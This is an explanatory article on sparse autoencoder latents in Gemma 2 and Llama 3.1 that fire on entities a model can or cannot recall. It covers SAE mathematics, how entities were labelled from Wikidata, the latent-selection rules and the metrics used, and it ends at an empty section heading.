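# Sparse autoencoder latents that mark entities as known or unknown in language models

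## What these latents are and how they were found

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can recall facts about some entities (named things such as players, films, cities or songs) but not others. When asked about an entity it has no facts about, a model may decline to answer, or it may invent something, which researchers call hallucinating. Known-entity latents are internal features that become active on names the model can recall facts about, while unknown-entity latents become active on names where recall fails.

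Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported these latents in *Do I Know This Entity?*, which appeared in November 2024 and then at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They studied what happens when a model has no facts to retrieve, whereas earlier work on factual recall had mostly studied how models retrieve facts they do have. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they found one latent that fires on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate what the two latents respond to, and measuring how reliably they respond requires a proper sample of names.

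### From a name to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, becomes four tokens in the models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B. Every layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

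$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention block adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to the stream, the scores behind those probabilities can be written as a sum with one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For the same reason, a researcher can add a vector at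 some layer and let the model continue from there.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "Piet" therefore carries no information from the rest of the name, and only "nea", the last of the four tokens, can draw on all the others. This suggests that the meaning of a name gathers at its last token. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. At each layer, they translated the vector at a name's last token into the 50 vocabulary items it most resembled, and counted how many of these occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For Joe Montana, the list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the other positions they checked. Before the first layer, the best single token of a name averaged only 19.3% in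 GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this information. When they blocked attention in the middle and upper layers from the end of the prompt to the name, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

They traced most of the enrichment to the early MLPs. This may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention contributes more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models, although the contribution it measured was also at the last token of the name.

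Ferrando and colleagues therefore took their measurements at that position, the entity token. Their film titles show why this position is sensible. "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" end in the same word, so if a feature fires at "Men" in one title but not in the other, the difference must have come through attention from the earlier tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

The residual-stream vector at the entity token of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person can name. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and having only a few features present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to recover these features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each residual-stream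 vector as a sum of a few of them.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of the network, the encoder and the decoder, as follows:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The input $x$ is the residual-stream vector, which has $n$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and each row gives a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. Adding the bias vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to these sums gives $M$ pre-activations. JumpReLU then sets most of them to zero, and the entries of the resulting vector $f(x)$ measure how strongly each dictionary entry is present. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ by its entry in $f(x)$, sums the results and adds a constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to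 produce $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$.

For a single raw reading $z$ with threshold $\theta$, the JumpReLU function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

where $H$ is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A reading below the threshold becomes zero and a reading above it passes unchanged. Each dictionary entry learns its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain what this gains over the plain ReLU of earlier SAEs, which removes only negative readings. Suppose an entry reads about 1 when its feature is absent and about 5 when it is present. ReLU lets both through. One can lower the offset by 2 to get rid of the false reading, but then the true one shrinks from 5 to 3. A threshold of 2 returns 0 and 5.

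Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over billions of tokens of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead, which also shrinks activations that ought to be large. A count is harder to train on because a tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged, so its slope is zero and can't be used to adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues address this by estimating the slope of the average loss from the readings near the threshold.

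The two terms conflict because, for a dictionary of a given size, fewer active entries generally mean a worse reconstruction. An SAE is therefore always an approximation, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of how good one is. They call the dictionary entries "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever concepts the model itself may represent. The distinction matters because a latent in the SAE may not correspond to anything in the model, so showing that it does requires separate evidence.

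*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two views of a latent, the encoder view and the decoder view. A latent's activation is a number that changes from token to token and is zero on most of them. The latent fires on a token when that number is above zero. Its decoder direction is a fixed vector of length 1, the column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that the activation multiplies. The encoder row used to read the latent does not exactly match the decoder column used to write it, since they are separate parameters that training can move apart. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) had to add about 3.5 units along the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction to raise its raw reading by one unit.

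In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is entry 7957 in a dictionary for layer 13, and the unknown-entity latent is entry 11898 in one for layer 15. Ferrando and colleagues chose them from all layers as the latents whose firing best separates known from unknown entities across players, films, cities and songs. The SAEs were trained only for faithful, sparse reconstruction, without labels for known and unknown entities. The researchers used those labels only when they searched the finished dictionaries.

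### The public dictionaries

That search was possible because other groups had already trained and released the SAEs. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. Its main release contains more than 400 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues report using over a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk.

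Llama Scope does the same for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four places within a layer and two dictionary sizes (about 32,000 and 128,000 latents). During training, each SAE kept a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. That rule was replaced with a threshold afterwards, so the finished SAEs also behave like JumpReLU ones. Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity and unknown-entity latents with both suites, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Because two groups trained these suites in different ways on different models, the pair is less likely to be an accident of one SAE.

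Few academic groups could pay for such a suite themselves, which partly explains why so much of the evidence concerns these models. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

An SAE is not the only way to look for a distinction inside a model. If a researcher already has labels, it is simpler to fit a probe, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the standard form, logistic regression:

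$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(x \cdot w)$$

Here $y$ is the label (say, 1 for a known entity), $w$ is a learned direction with one weight per dimension, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An even simpler probe uses the average vector of the known entities minus that of the unknown ones as its direction. A probe can weight every dimension of the stream to fit the labels, whereas a latent's direction is already fixed, so probes are a natural baseline for the latents. A probe that works well shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that the model uses it.

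Probes and latents are usually compared by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of known entities, this is the probability that a randomly chosen known entity scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off between "known" and "unknown" is set. Ties matter particularly for SAE latents, because a pair counts as only half when the latent fires on neither entity, however reliable the latent is when it does fire.

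Both methods observe the model without changing its activations. In steering, researchers add a multiple $\alpha$ of some direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model runs and observe how the output changes.

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes the direction by running two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. An SAE provides the direction without this step, because a latent's decoder column is the vector that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it usually needs less data than further training. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because nothing in the formula keeps the edited vector within the range that ordinary text produces, so a strong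 effect may come from a state the model would never reach by itself.

### From base model to chat model

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it completes "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" with a name. A chat model is the same network after further training to answer users, which can include learning when not to answer. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which mentions training data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals. An abstention is a reply that gives no answer, for the stated reason that the model does not know, cannot find out or doubts that the entity exists. Some of the literature calls this knowledge refusal, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

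Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so both latents come from the base model, although users are interested in the chat model's abstentions. Ferrando and colleagues applied the latents to the chat model and could steer it towards abstaining or inventing an answer. They interpret the latents as a limited form of self-knowledge, possibly specific to factual recall. Later work, notably by Che and Li, disputes how much the model relies on them.

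Three questions remain. The first is whether the latents also distinguish known from unknown entities of types other than the players, films, cities and songs used to select them. The second is whether a latent found in the base model still means the same thing after chat training has taught the model to abstain. The third is whether the latents cause the model to answer or are only active when other mechanisms cause it to.

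## Deciding which entities a model knows

To find latents that separate known from unknown entities, researchers need a list of names, each labeled as known or unknown to the model. They can question the model about each entity and grade its answers, or assume that it knows famous entities and doesn't know obscure or invented ones. They can't take the labels from the training data, because Google has not published the text used to train Gemma 2, and a name may occur in that text without the model learning any facts it can use. Ferrando and colleagues questioned the model. Their labels determine which latents they select and what every later AUROC measures, so labeling mistakes affect all the results that follow.

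### The Wikidata dataset

Ferrando and colleagues took their entities from Wikidata, a free database in which a program can look up, for example, who directed a film.

| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
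| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year of publication, genre |

For each attribute, they wrote the start of a sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and let the model finish it. They compared the continuation with the Wikidata entry by fuzzy string matching, which accepts text that is close to the right answer as well as text that is identical. If $K$ is the number of attributes the model gets right for an entity, the label is

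$$
\text{label} =
\begin{cases}
\text{known} & \text{if } K \geq 2 \\
\text{none (entity discarded)} & \text{if } K = 1 \\
\text{unknown} & \text{if } K = 0
\end{cases}
$$

They then split the entities into a training set (50%), a validation set (10%) and a test set (40%). They use the training set to choose the latents, the validation set to choose how strongly to steer, and the test set to check whether the results hold for entities not used in either choice.

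The next table applies these steps to "12 Angry Men". The correct values are real, but the model's answers are invented examples, not output from Gemma.

| Attribute | Correct value | Model's answer (invented) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Sidney Lumet | Sydney Lumet | Right |
| Screenwriter | Reginald Rose | Rod Serling | Wrong |
| Release date | 1957 | 1962 | Wrong |
| Genre | Drama | Drama | Right |
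| Duration | 96 minutes | 120 minutes | Wrong |
| Cast | Henry Fonda and others | Gregory Peck | Wrong |

Here $K$ is 2, so the film counts as known even though four of the six answers are wrong. If the model had also named the wrong director, only the genre would be right, and the researchers would drop the film from the dataset. If it had got the genre wrong too, by calling the film a comedy, the film would count as unknown. The label applies to the whole film and doesn't indicate whether any particular answer is correct. After labeling the film, the researchers record the model's residual-stream vector at "Men", the entity token, as an example of a known entity.

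### Lucky guesses and string matching

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may correctly guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or fail to recall the attributes the researchers chose for an entity it does know. They wanted a reasonable division of the entities, not a perfect one.

The genre in the example shows how guessing can matter. Suppose a model knows nothing about an entity and guesses each of its $n$ attributes correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the entity still ends up labelled known is

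$$
P(K \geq 2) = 1 - (1-p)^n - n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}
$$

If $p$ were 0.2, this would be about 10% for a player with three attributes, 18% for a city or song with four and 34% for a film with six. The same rule is therefore looser for films than for players. In practice, some attributes are much easier to guess than others. A model is very unlikely to guess a birth date by chance, but "drama" fits many films, and a city's name often suggests its country.

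The unknown class may also be biased for cities. One correct guess is enough to remove a city from it, so the cities that remain tend to be those whose names do not reveal their country. A latent that responds to how strongly a name suggests a country could then appear to separate known from unknown cities. Requiring a latent to work on players, films and songs as well makes this error less likely.

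String matching also introduces errors. Ferrando and colleagues used a Python library called thefuzz. Its simplest score runs from 0 to 100 and is twice the number of characters that two strings share in the same order, divided by their total length and multiplied by 100. The misspelling "Sydney Lumet" scores 92 against "Sidney Lumet", but the surname "Lumet" alone scores only 59 against the full name, while "120 minutes" scores 76 against "96 minutes". Any cut-off low enough to accept the surname would therefore also accept the wrong duration. The library also offers scores for partial matches, which would accept the surname, so the labels depend to some extent on the choice of score and cut-off.

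A much larger labelling project gives some idea of how often such errors happen. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Answers counted as correct if they contained an accepted form of the right answer. In a pilot with 200 English questions, adding alternative forms of the names raised the number of facts counted as known from 6 to 30. Even with these additions, the grader disagreed with a language-model judge on 4.6% to 13.4% of cases, depending on the model, and in most of these the judge accepted an answer that the string match rejected. The percentages don't apply to other matching methods, but they suggest that string matching is more likely to make a model look ignorant than knowledgeable.

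### Facts that the model stores but does not recall

A model may also answer wrongly because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question at that point. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two asked for the second entity in the fact, and two asked for the first. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

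They collected eight responses to each question $q$ and calculated the share of correct answers, $g(q)$, among those that a grader could mark as right or wrong. A model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the storage tests $\mathcal{E}_f$, and knows it if it passes all of the recall questions $Q_f$:

$$
\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5
\qquad\qquad
\text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5
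$$

By this measure, the frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). Recall failed most often for rare facts. In frontier models, popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding but often by more than 25 points in recall.

Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from their definitions, since encoding requires one success and recall requires four. The frontier figures are also a poor guide to a small model such as Gemma 2 2B. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models improve mainly by encoding more facts, so a small model probably has not encoded many of the facts it gets wrong.

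Results from Aijaz and colleagues also suggest that facts are missing from the model. For 91–98% of the facts they labelled unknown, none of eight attempts produced the right answer. But all eight attempts used the same question, whereas Calderon and colleagues changed the question's wording and direction and supplied the surrounding text. The repeated attempts therefore cannot show that a different prompt would also fail, and Aijaz and colleagues leave open whether the facts are absent or just impossible to extract.

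The name used for an entity can affect how accurately a model answers questions about it. Che and Li asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B the same questions about 500 entities under a common name and a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. The model's stored facts were the same in both cases, so a "known" or "unknown" label obtained under one name may not hold under another.

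"Unknown" in the Wikidata dataset therefore means that the model did not produce the facts in response to these prompts. This is close to what Ferrando and colleagues wanted, since they describe entity recognition as whether a model can recall facts about an entity. However, activity in the unknown-entity latent does not mean that the model has no facts about the entity stored anywhere.

### The discarded middle

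Lucky guesses and failed recall put some entities in the wrong class. If these errors are random, they make a good latent look worse than it is. Discarding the entities with exactly one right answer makes a latent look better than it is, because it removes the hardest cases to classify.

The cases in between are worth discarding because their labels are unreliable. Aijaz and colleagues also used a middle category, "weak", for facts that a model got right in at least 25% but less than 75% of its attempts. When they labelled about 5,000 facts again with fresh answers from the same model, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did.

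A high AUROC on the Wikidata dataset applies only to clear cases. People also ask chatbots about entities for which the model has only one or two facts, and a detector built from these latents would have to classify those too. Aijaz and colleagues similarly trained a probe on known facts and facts the model never got right, leaving the harder test with weak facts for later work.

### Labels based on fame

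Some later studies label entities without querying the model. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses famous, obscure and invented Polish names, with 42 of each in every set. This method is quicker than grading answers and avoids string matching, but it relies on an assumption about what the model has probably seen instead of testing what it knows.

That assumption can be far from true. Brzezinka asked four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, who each of 42 famous athletes was, and collected five answers per athlete. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers satisfied a strict judge for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Some answers failed only because a length limit cut them off, and with a more lenient judge the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even then, the smallest model gave at least one bad answer about most of the athletes, so "familiar"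 is a more accurate name than "known" for a label based on fame.

The choice of contrast names also affects what a test can show. A detector that separates famous from invented names may be responding to familiarity, or to the unusual look of the invented names. Comparing famous names with obscure real ones removes the second possibility, because all the names are real. Famous names still appear more often in text, so this comparison tests whether the detector tracks exposure to a name, not whether the model has learned any facts about the entity it names.

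Both contrasts divide the names into two groups, although fame is a matter of degree. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) therefore sorted 1,200 real Polish entities into deciles by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. Deciles can show whether a signal rises gradually with popularity, including among the moderately popular entities that the Wikidata rule tends to discard. However, page views measure what Wikipedia's readers look up, and models differ in how well they know those entities. The largest Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least viewed decile to 68% in the most viewed, where Qwen3-14B, a multilingual model of similar size, reached only 16%.

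Release dates offer another shortcut. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 songs released after their models' training data ended, which the models should not know, regardless of what they answer. This method is not fully reliable, because a new song can share its title with something older.

Of these schemes, only the Wikidata rule tests whether the model can produce correct facts about each entity. The others are useful as checks on it because they don't depend on guessing or string matching. If a latent separates known from unknown entities under several schemes, the separation is less likely to result from errors in any one of them.

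### Why each model needs its own labels

Grading answers is expensive, and it would be convenient to label a set of entities once and use the labels for every model. The results of Aijaz and colleagues show how far this would work. They labelled the same facts separately for each of their five models, which range from 8 to 120 billion parameters, and compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined:

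$$
J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}
$$

For pairs of models from different families, the similarity was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16–0.61 for known ones. This means that 39–84% of the facts known to at least one model in a pair were known to only one. Label noise explains little of this disagreement, because labelling the same model twice gave a similarity of 0.87 for known facts.

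Relative to chance, models resemble each other more in what they know than in what they don't. The facts were deliberately obscure, and each model failed on 67–93% of them in a given language, so the sets of unknown facts had to overlap heavily. If two models each failed on a random 85% of the facts, the Jaccard similarity of their unknown sets would be about 0.74. If each knew a random 10%, the similarity of their known sets would be about 0.05. The actual overlap was 1.1–1.6 times the chance value for unknown facts and 5–12 times for known ones, so what models know is far from random. Whether one model's labels can be reused for another, however, depends on the absolute overlap. One model's unknown labels were correct for another 76–99% of the time, but its known labels would often be wrong.

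These are single facts, not entities. With better-known material, the unknown sets would be smaller and would probably overlap less, which would make borrowed labels even less reliable. Model size also matters within a family. Gemma 4 31B recalled nearly twice as many of the Arabic facts as Gemma 4 12B, so labels from the smaller model would mark as unknown many facts that the larger one can recall.

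Ferrando and colleagues ran their prompts on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and followed the same method for Llama 3.1 8B. Their labels come from completions by base models, but Che and Li applied the released labels to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A base model and its chat version should share far more knowledge than two unrelated models, but their answers can still differ. In the Arabic study, just switching on thinking in Gemma 4 12B raised the share of known Arabic facts from 6.5% to 9.0%.

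Labelling entities from the chat model's own answers would raise a different problem, because the chat model sometimes abstains, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. When Brzezinka used a language model to grade Gemma 4 12B's answers, the grader marked about 88% of the explicit refusals as factually correct. If abstentions were counted as correct, an entity on which the chat model always abstains would be labelled as known.

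## Finding the latents

Once every entity has a label, the search for latents is mostly counting. Ferrando and colleagues searched for the known-entity latent as follows:

1. Run the base model on prompts about the entities in the training set.
2. At every layer, read the residual-stream vector at the entity token.
3. Pass each vector through the encoder of that layer's SAE and record which latents fire.
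4. For each latent and each entity type, calculate the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities on which the latent fires. Subtract the second share from the first to get the separation score.
5. Take the lowest of the latent's four scores.
6. Discard latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Of the rest, keep the latent whose lowest score is highest.

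Reversing the subtraction in step 4 gives the unknown-entity latent.

### The separation score

Let $a_{\ell,j}(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ in the dictionary for layer $\ell$. If the training set has $N^{\text{known}}_t$ known entities of type $t$, the latent's firing rate on them is

$$
f^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j} = \frac{1}{N^{\text{known}}_t} \sum_{i=1}^{N^{\text{known}}_t} \mathbb{1}\left[a_{\ell,j}\left(x^{\text{known}}_{\ell,i}\right) > 0\right]
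$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the latent fires on entity $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The rate on unknown entities has the same form, and the two separation scores are

$$
s^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown},t}_{\ell,j}
\qquad\qquad
s^{\text{unknown},t}_{\ell,j} = -\,s^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j}
$$

If a latent fires on 780 of 1,000 known players and 80 of 1,000 unknown ones, its known separation score for players is 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70. A latent that fires on every name or on none scores 0.

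The score has a simple relation to the AUROC. If a detector uses only whether the latent fires, it ranks a pair correctly when the latent fires on the known entity and not on the unknown one. Pairs on which it fires twice or not at all are ties and count half. Adding these up gives

$$
\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + s}{2}
$$

so a separation score of 0.70 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85. A detector that also uses the strength of the activation can do better or worse than this.

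### Taking the minimum over types

The selection rule in steps 5 and 6 is

$$
\text{known-entity latent} = \underset{\ell,\,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j}
$$

with the maximum taken over all latents that pass the 2% filter. These invented scores show how it works:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
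| Generalist | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The generalist ranks higher, although the specialist has the higher mean and is much better on three of the four types. The specialist would be the better choice for a system that only answered questions about basketball players, where its AUROC would be 0.975 and the generalist's 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues accept that loss because they want a general signal of recognition. A latent that fails on songs may respond to something that merely accompanies knowledge of players, films and cities.

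The rule also gives a lot of weight to the entity type with the noisiest labels. If a share $a$ of the entities labelled known are really unknown, a share $b$ of those labelled unknown are really known, and the errors are unrelated to the latent, then the measured score is $(1-a-b)$ times the true score. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, a true score of 0.80 shrinks to 0.60. Every latent's score on that type shrinks by the same proportion, so that type will often supply the minimum and determine which latent is selected.

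On the other hand, a high minimum on thousands of entities is very unlikely to be a fluke of searching many latents. The dictionary that contains the unknown-entity latent has 16,384 entries, and 26 layers of that size would hold about 426,000 candidates. If each candidate fired at random on half the names, independently of the others, and each type had 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown entities, the best candidate would still reach a separation of about 0.10 on any one type, but the best minimum over four types would be only about 0.04.

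Ferrando and colleagues added the Pile filter so that the latents would be specific to entity tokens. Whether a latent passes depends somewhat on the choice of text. The unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B is active on 1.05% of tokens in the Pile sample on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. On FineWeb, a collection of web pages, Ferrando and colleagues found that the same latent fired on 0.5% of tokens and the known-entity latent on 0.6%, both well under the limit. But the unknown-entity latent they chose in Llama 3.1 8B fired on 2.6% of FineWeb tokens, so it would have failed the same test there.

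### Results by layer

In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rise through the early layers, peak at about layer 9 and then level off. To see where the most general latents are, Ferrando and colleagues also applied the minimum rule within each layer:

$$
\text{MaxMin}^{\text{known}}_{\ell} = \max_{j}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j}
$$

This score is highest in the middle layers for both known and unknown entities. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret this pattern as a hierarchy in which early layers have weaker, more specialised latents and middle layers have better ones that work across entity types.

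That reading fits Geva and colleagues' finding that a name's last token is gradually enriched across layers. The profile is indirect evidence, though, because each layer's SAE was trained separately. A low score at layer 4 could mean that the model does not yet represent the distinction, or that that layer's SAE spread it over several latents, none of which separates the classes well alone.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent (number 7957, layer 13) and the unknown-entity latent (number 11898, layer 15) both lie near the middle of the network. Che and Li place the top unknown-entity latent of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 of 32. On held-out entities, they measured AUROCs of 0.874 for Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent and 0.745 for its unknown-entity latent.

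Anyone who wants to look up these latents has to watch the layer numbers. Software for studying transformers often distinguishes the residual stream just before a layer, "resid_pre", from the stream just after it, "resid_post". Nothing happens between layers, so the vector that leaves layer 14 is the vector that enters layer 15:

$$
\text{resid\_pre}(15) = \text{resid\_post}(14)
$$

Che and Li point out that Ferrando and colleagues number the site by the layer it enters, whereas Gemma Scope numbers it by the layer it leaves. The unknown-entity latent is therefore latent 11898 in Gemma Scope's layer 14 dictionary, and the known-entity latent should likewise be latent 7957 in the layer 12 dictionary. Using the wrong layer gives an unrelated latent, since each dictionary has its own numbering. For instance, latent 11898 in the layer 12 dictionary has the label "terms related to medical conditions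 and their implications" on Neuronpedia.

The website's description of the correct latent, written automatically by the language model GPT-4o mini, is "proper nouns and names associated with various individuals and entities". It correctly identifies that the latent responds to names but omits that it responds more strongly to unfamiliar ones, so a researcher searching the descriptions for "unknown" would have missed it. Comparing names labeled known with names labeled unknown revealed this difference.

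A high separation score does not guarantee that a latent has much influence on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, Ferrando and colleagues steered with unknown-entity latents and with ten random latents, and measured later layers' attention to the entity. The top-ranked unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than the random latent in only one of the ten comparisons, while the second-ranked one did so in nine. The selection rule is based only on when latents fire, so it could not favor the more influential one.

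### Two detectors, not one scale

The two latents are separate dictionary entries, each with its own encoder weights, bias and threshold, rather than opposite ends of a single scale. In Gemma 2 2B they belong to different dictionaries, with two layers of the model between them. Neither latent's activation is used to compute the other's, so a name can activate one, both or neither.

SAE activations also can't be negative, so if the model represented familiarity as a single direction, with recognised names at one end and unrecognised names at the other, an SAE would need at least two latents to cover both ends. Names in the middle could activate neither latent.

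Ferrando and colleagues report how often each latent fired on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The final column of the table subtracts both rates from 100% to give the minimum share of titles in the last case, where neither latent fired. The actual share would be higher if some titles activated both latents.

| Model | Known-entity latent fires | Unknown-entity latent fires | Neither fires |
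|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | at least 10.6% |

The rates differ in the expected direction in all three models. However, the unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B failed to fire on almost half of the songs, and neither latent fired on at least two in five. The absence of an "unknown" signal is therefore weak evidence that the model knows a song. The known-entity latent of the 9B model fired on more than a fifth of the new titles, though some of these may share a name with older songs.

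### Counting firings or comparing averages

The separation score treats a latent that barely exceeds its threshold the same as one that fires strongly. For a different task, finding latents in chat models that distinguish correct from incorrect answers, Ferrando and colleagues used the strength of the activations instead. They ranked latents by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated uncertainty. For known and unknown entities, the same statistic would be

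$$
t_{\ell,j} = \frac{\mu^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - \mu^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j})^2}{N^{\text{known}}} + \dfrac{(\sigma^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j})^2}{N^{\text{unknown}}}}}
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation in each class.

The two methods can choose different latents. Suppose latent A fires with a strength of 5 on 70% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones. Latent B fires on every entity, with an average strength of 12 on known ones and 8 on unknown ones and a standard deviation of 2 in both classes. With 1,000 entities in each class, the results are:

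| Latent | Separation score | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 35 |
| B | 0 | 45 |

Counting selects A and ignores B, even though B's strength is quite informative. The t-statistic selects B. Counting fits the idea of a latent as a switch that marks a concept as present or absent, and it prevents a few very strong activations from dominating the result. But a search by firing rate will miss any latent that encodes familiarity as a matter of degree.

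Researchers can also use several latents instead of one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, that picks several latents using per-latent statistics and then fits a logistic-regression probe to them. A combination can cover entities that a single latent misses, but it is harder to interpret, and steering with it requires choosing how much of each latent to add.

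### Dictionary size and sparsity

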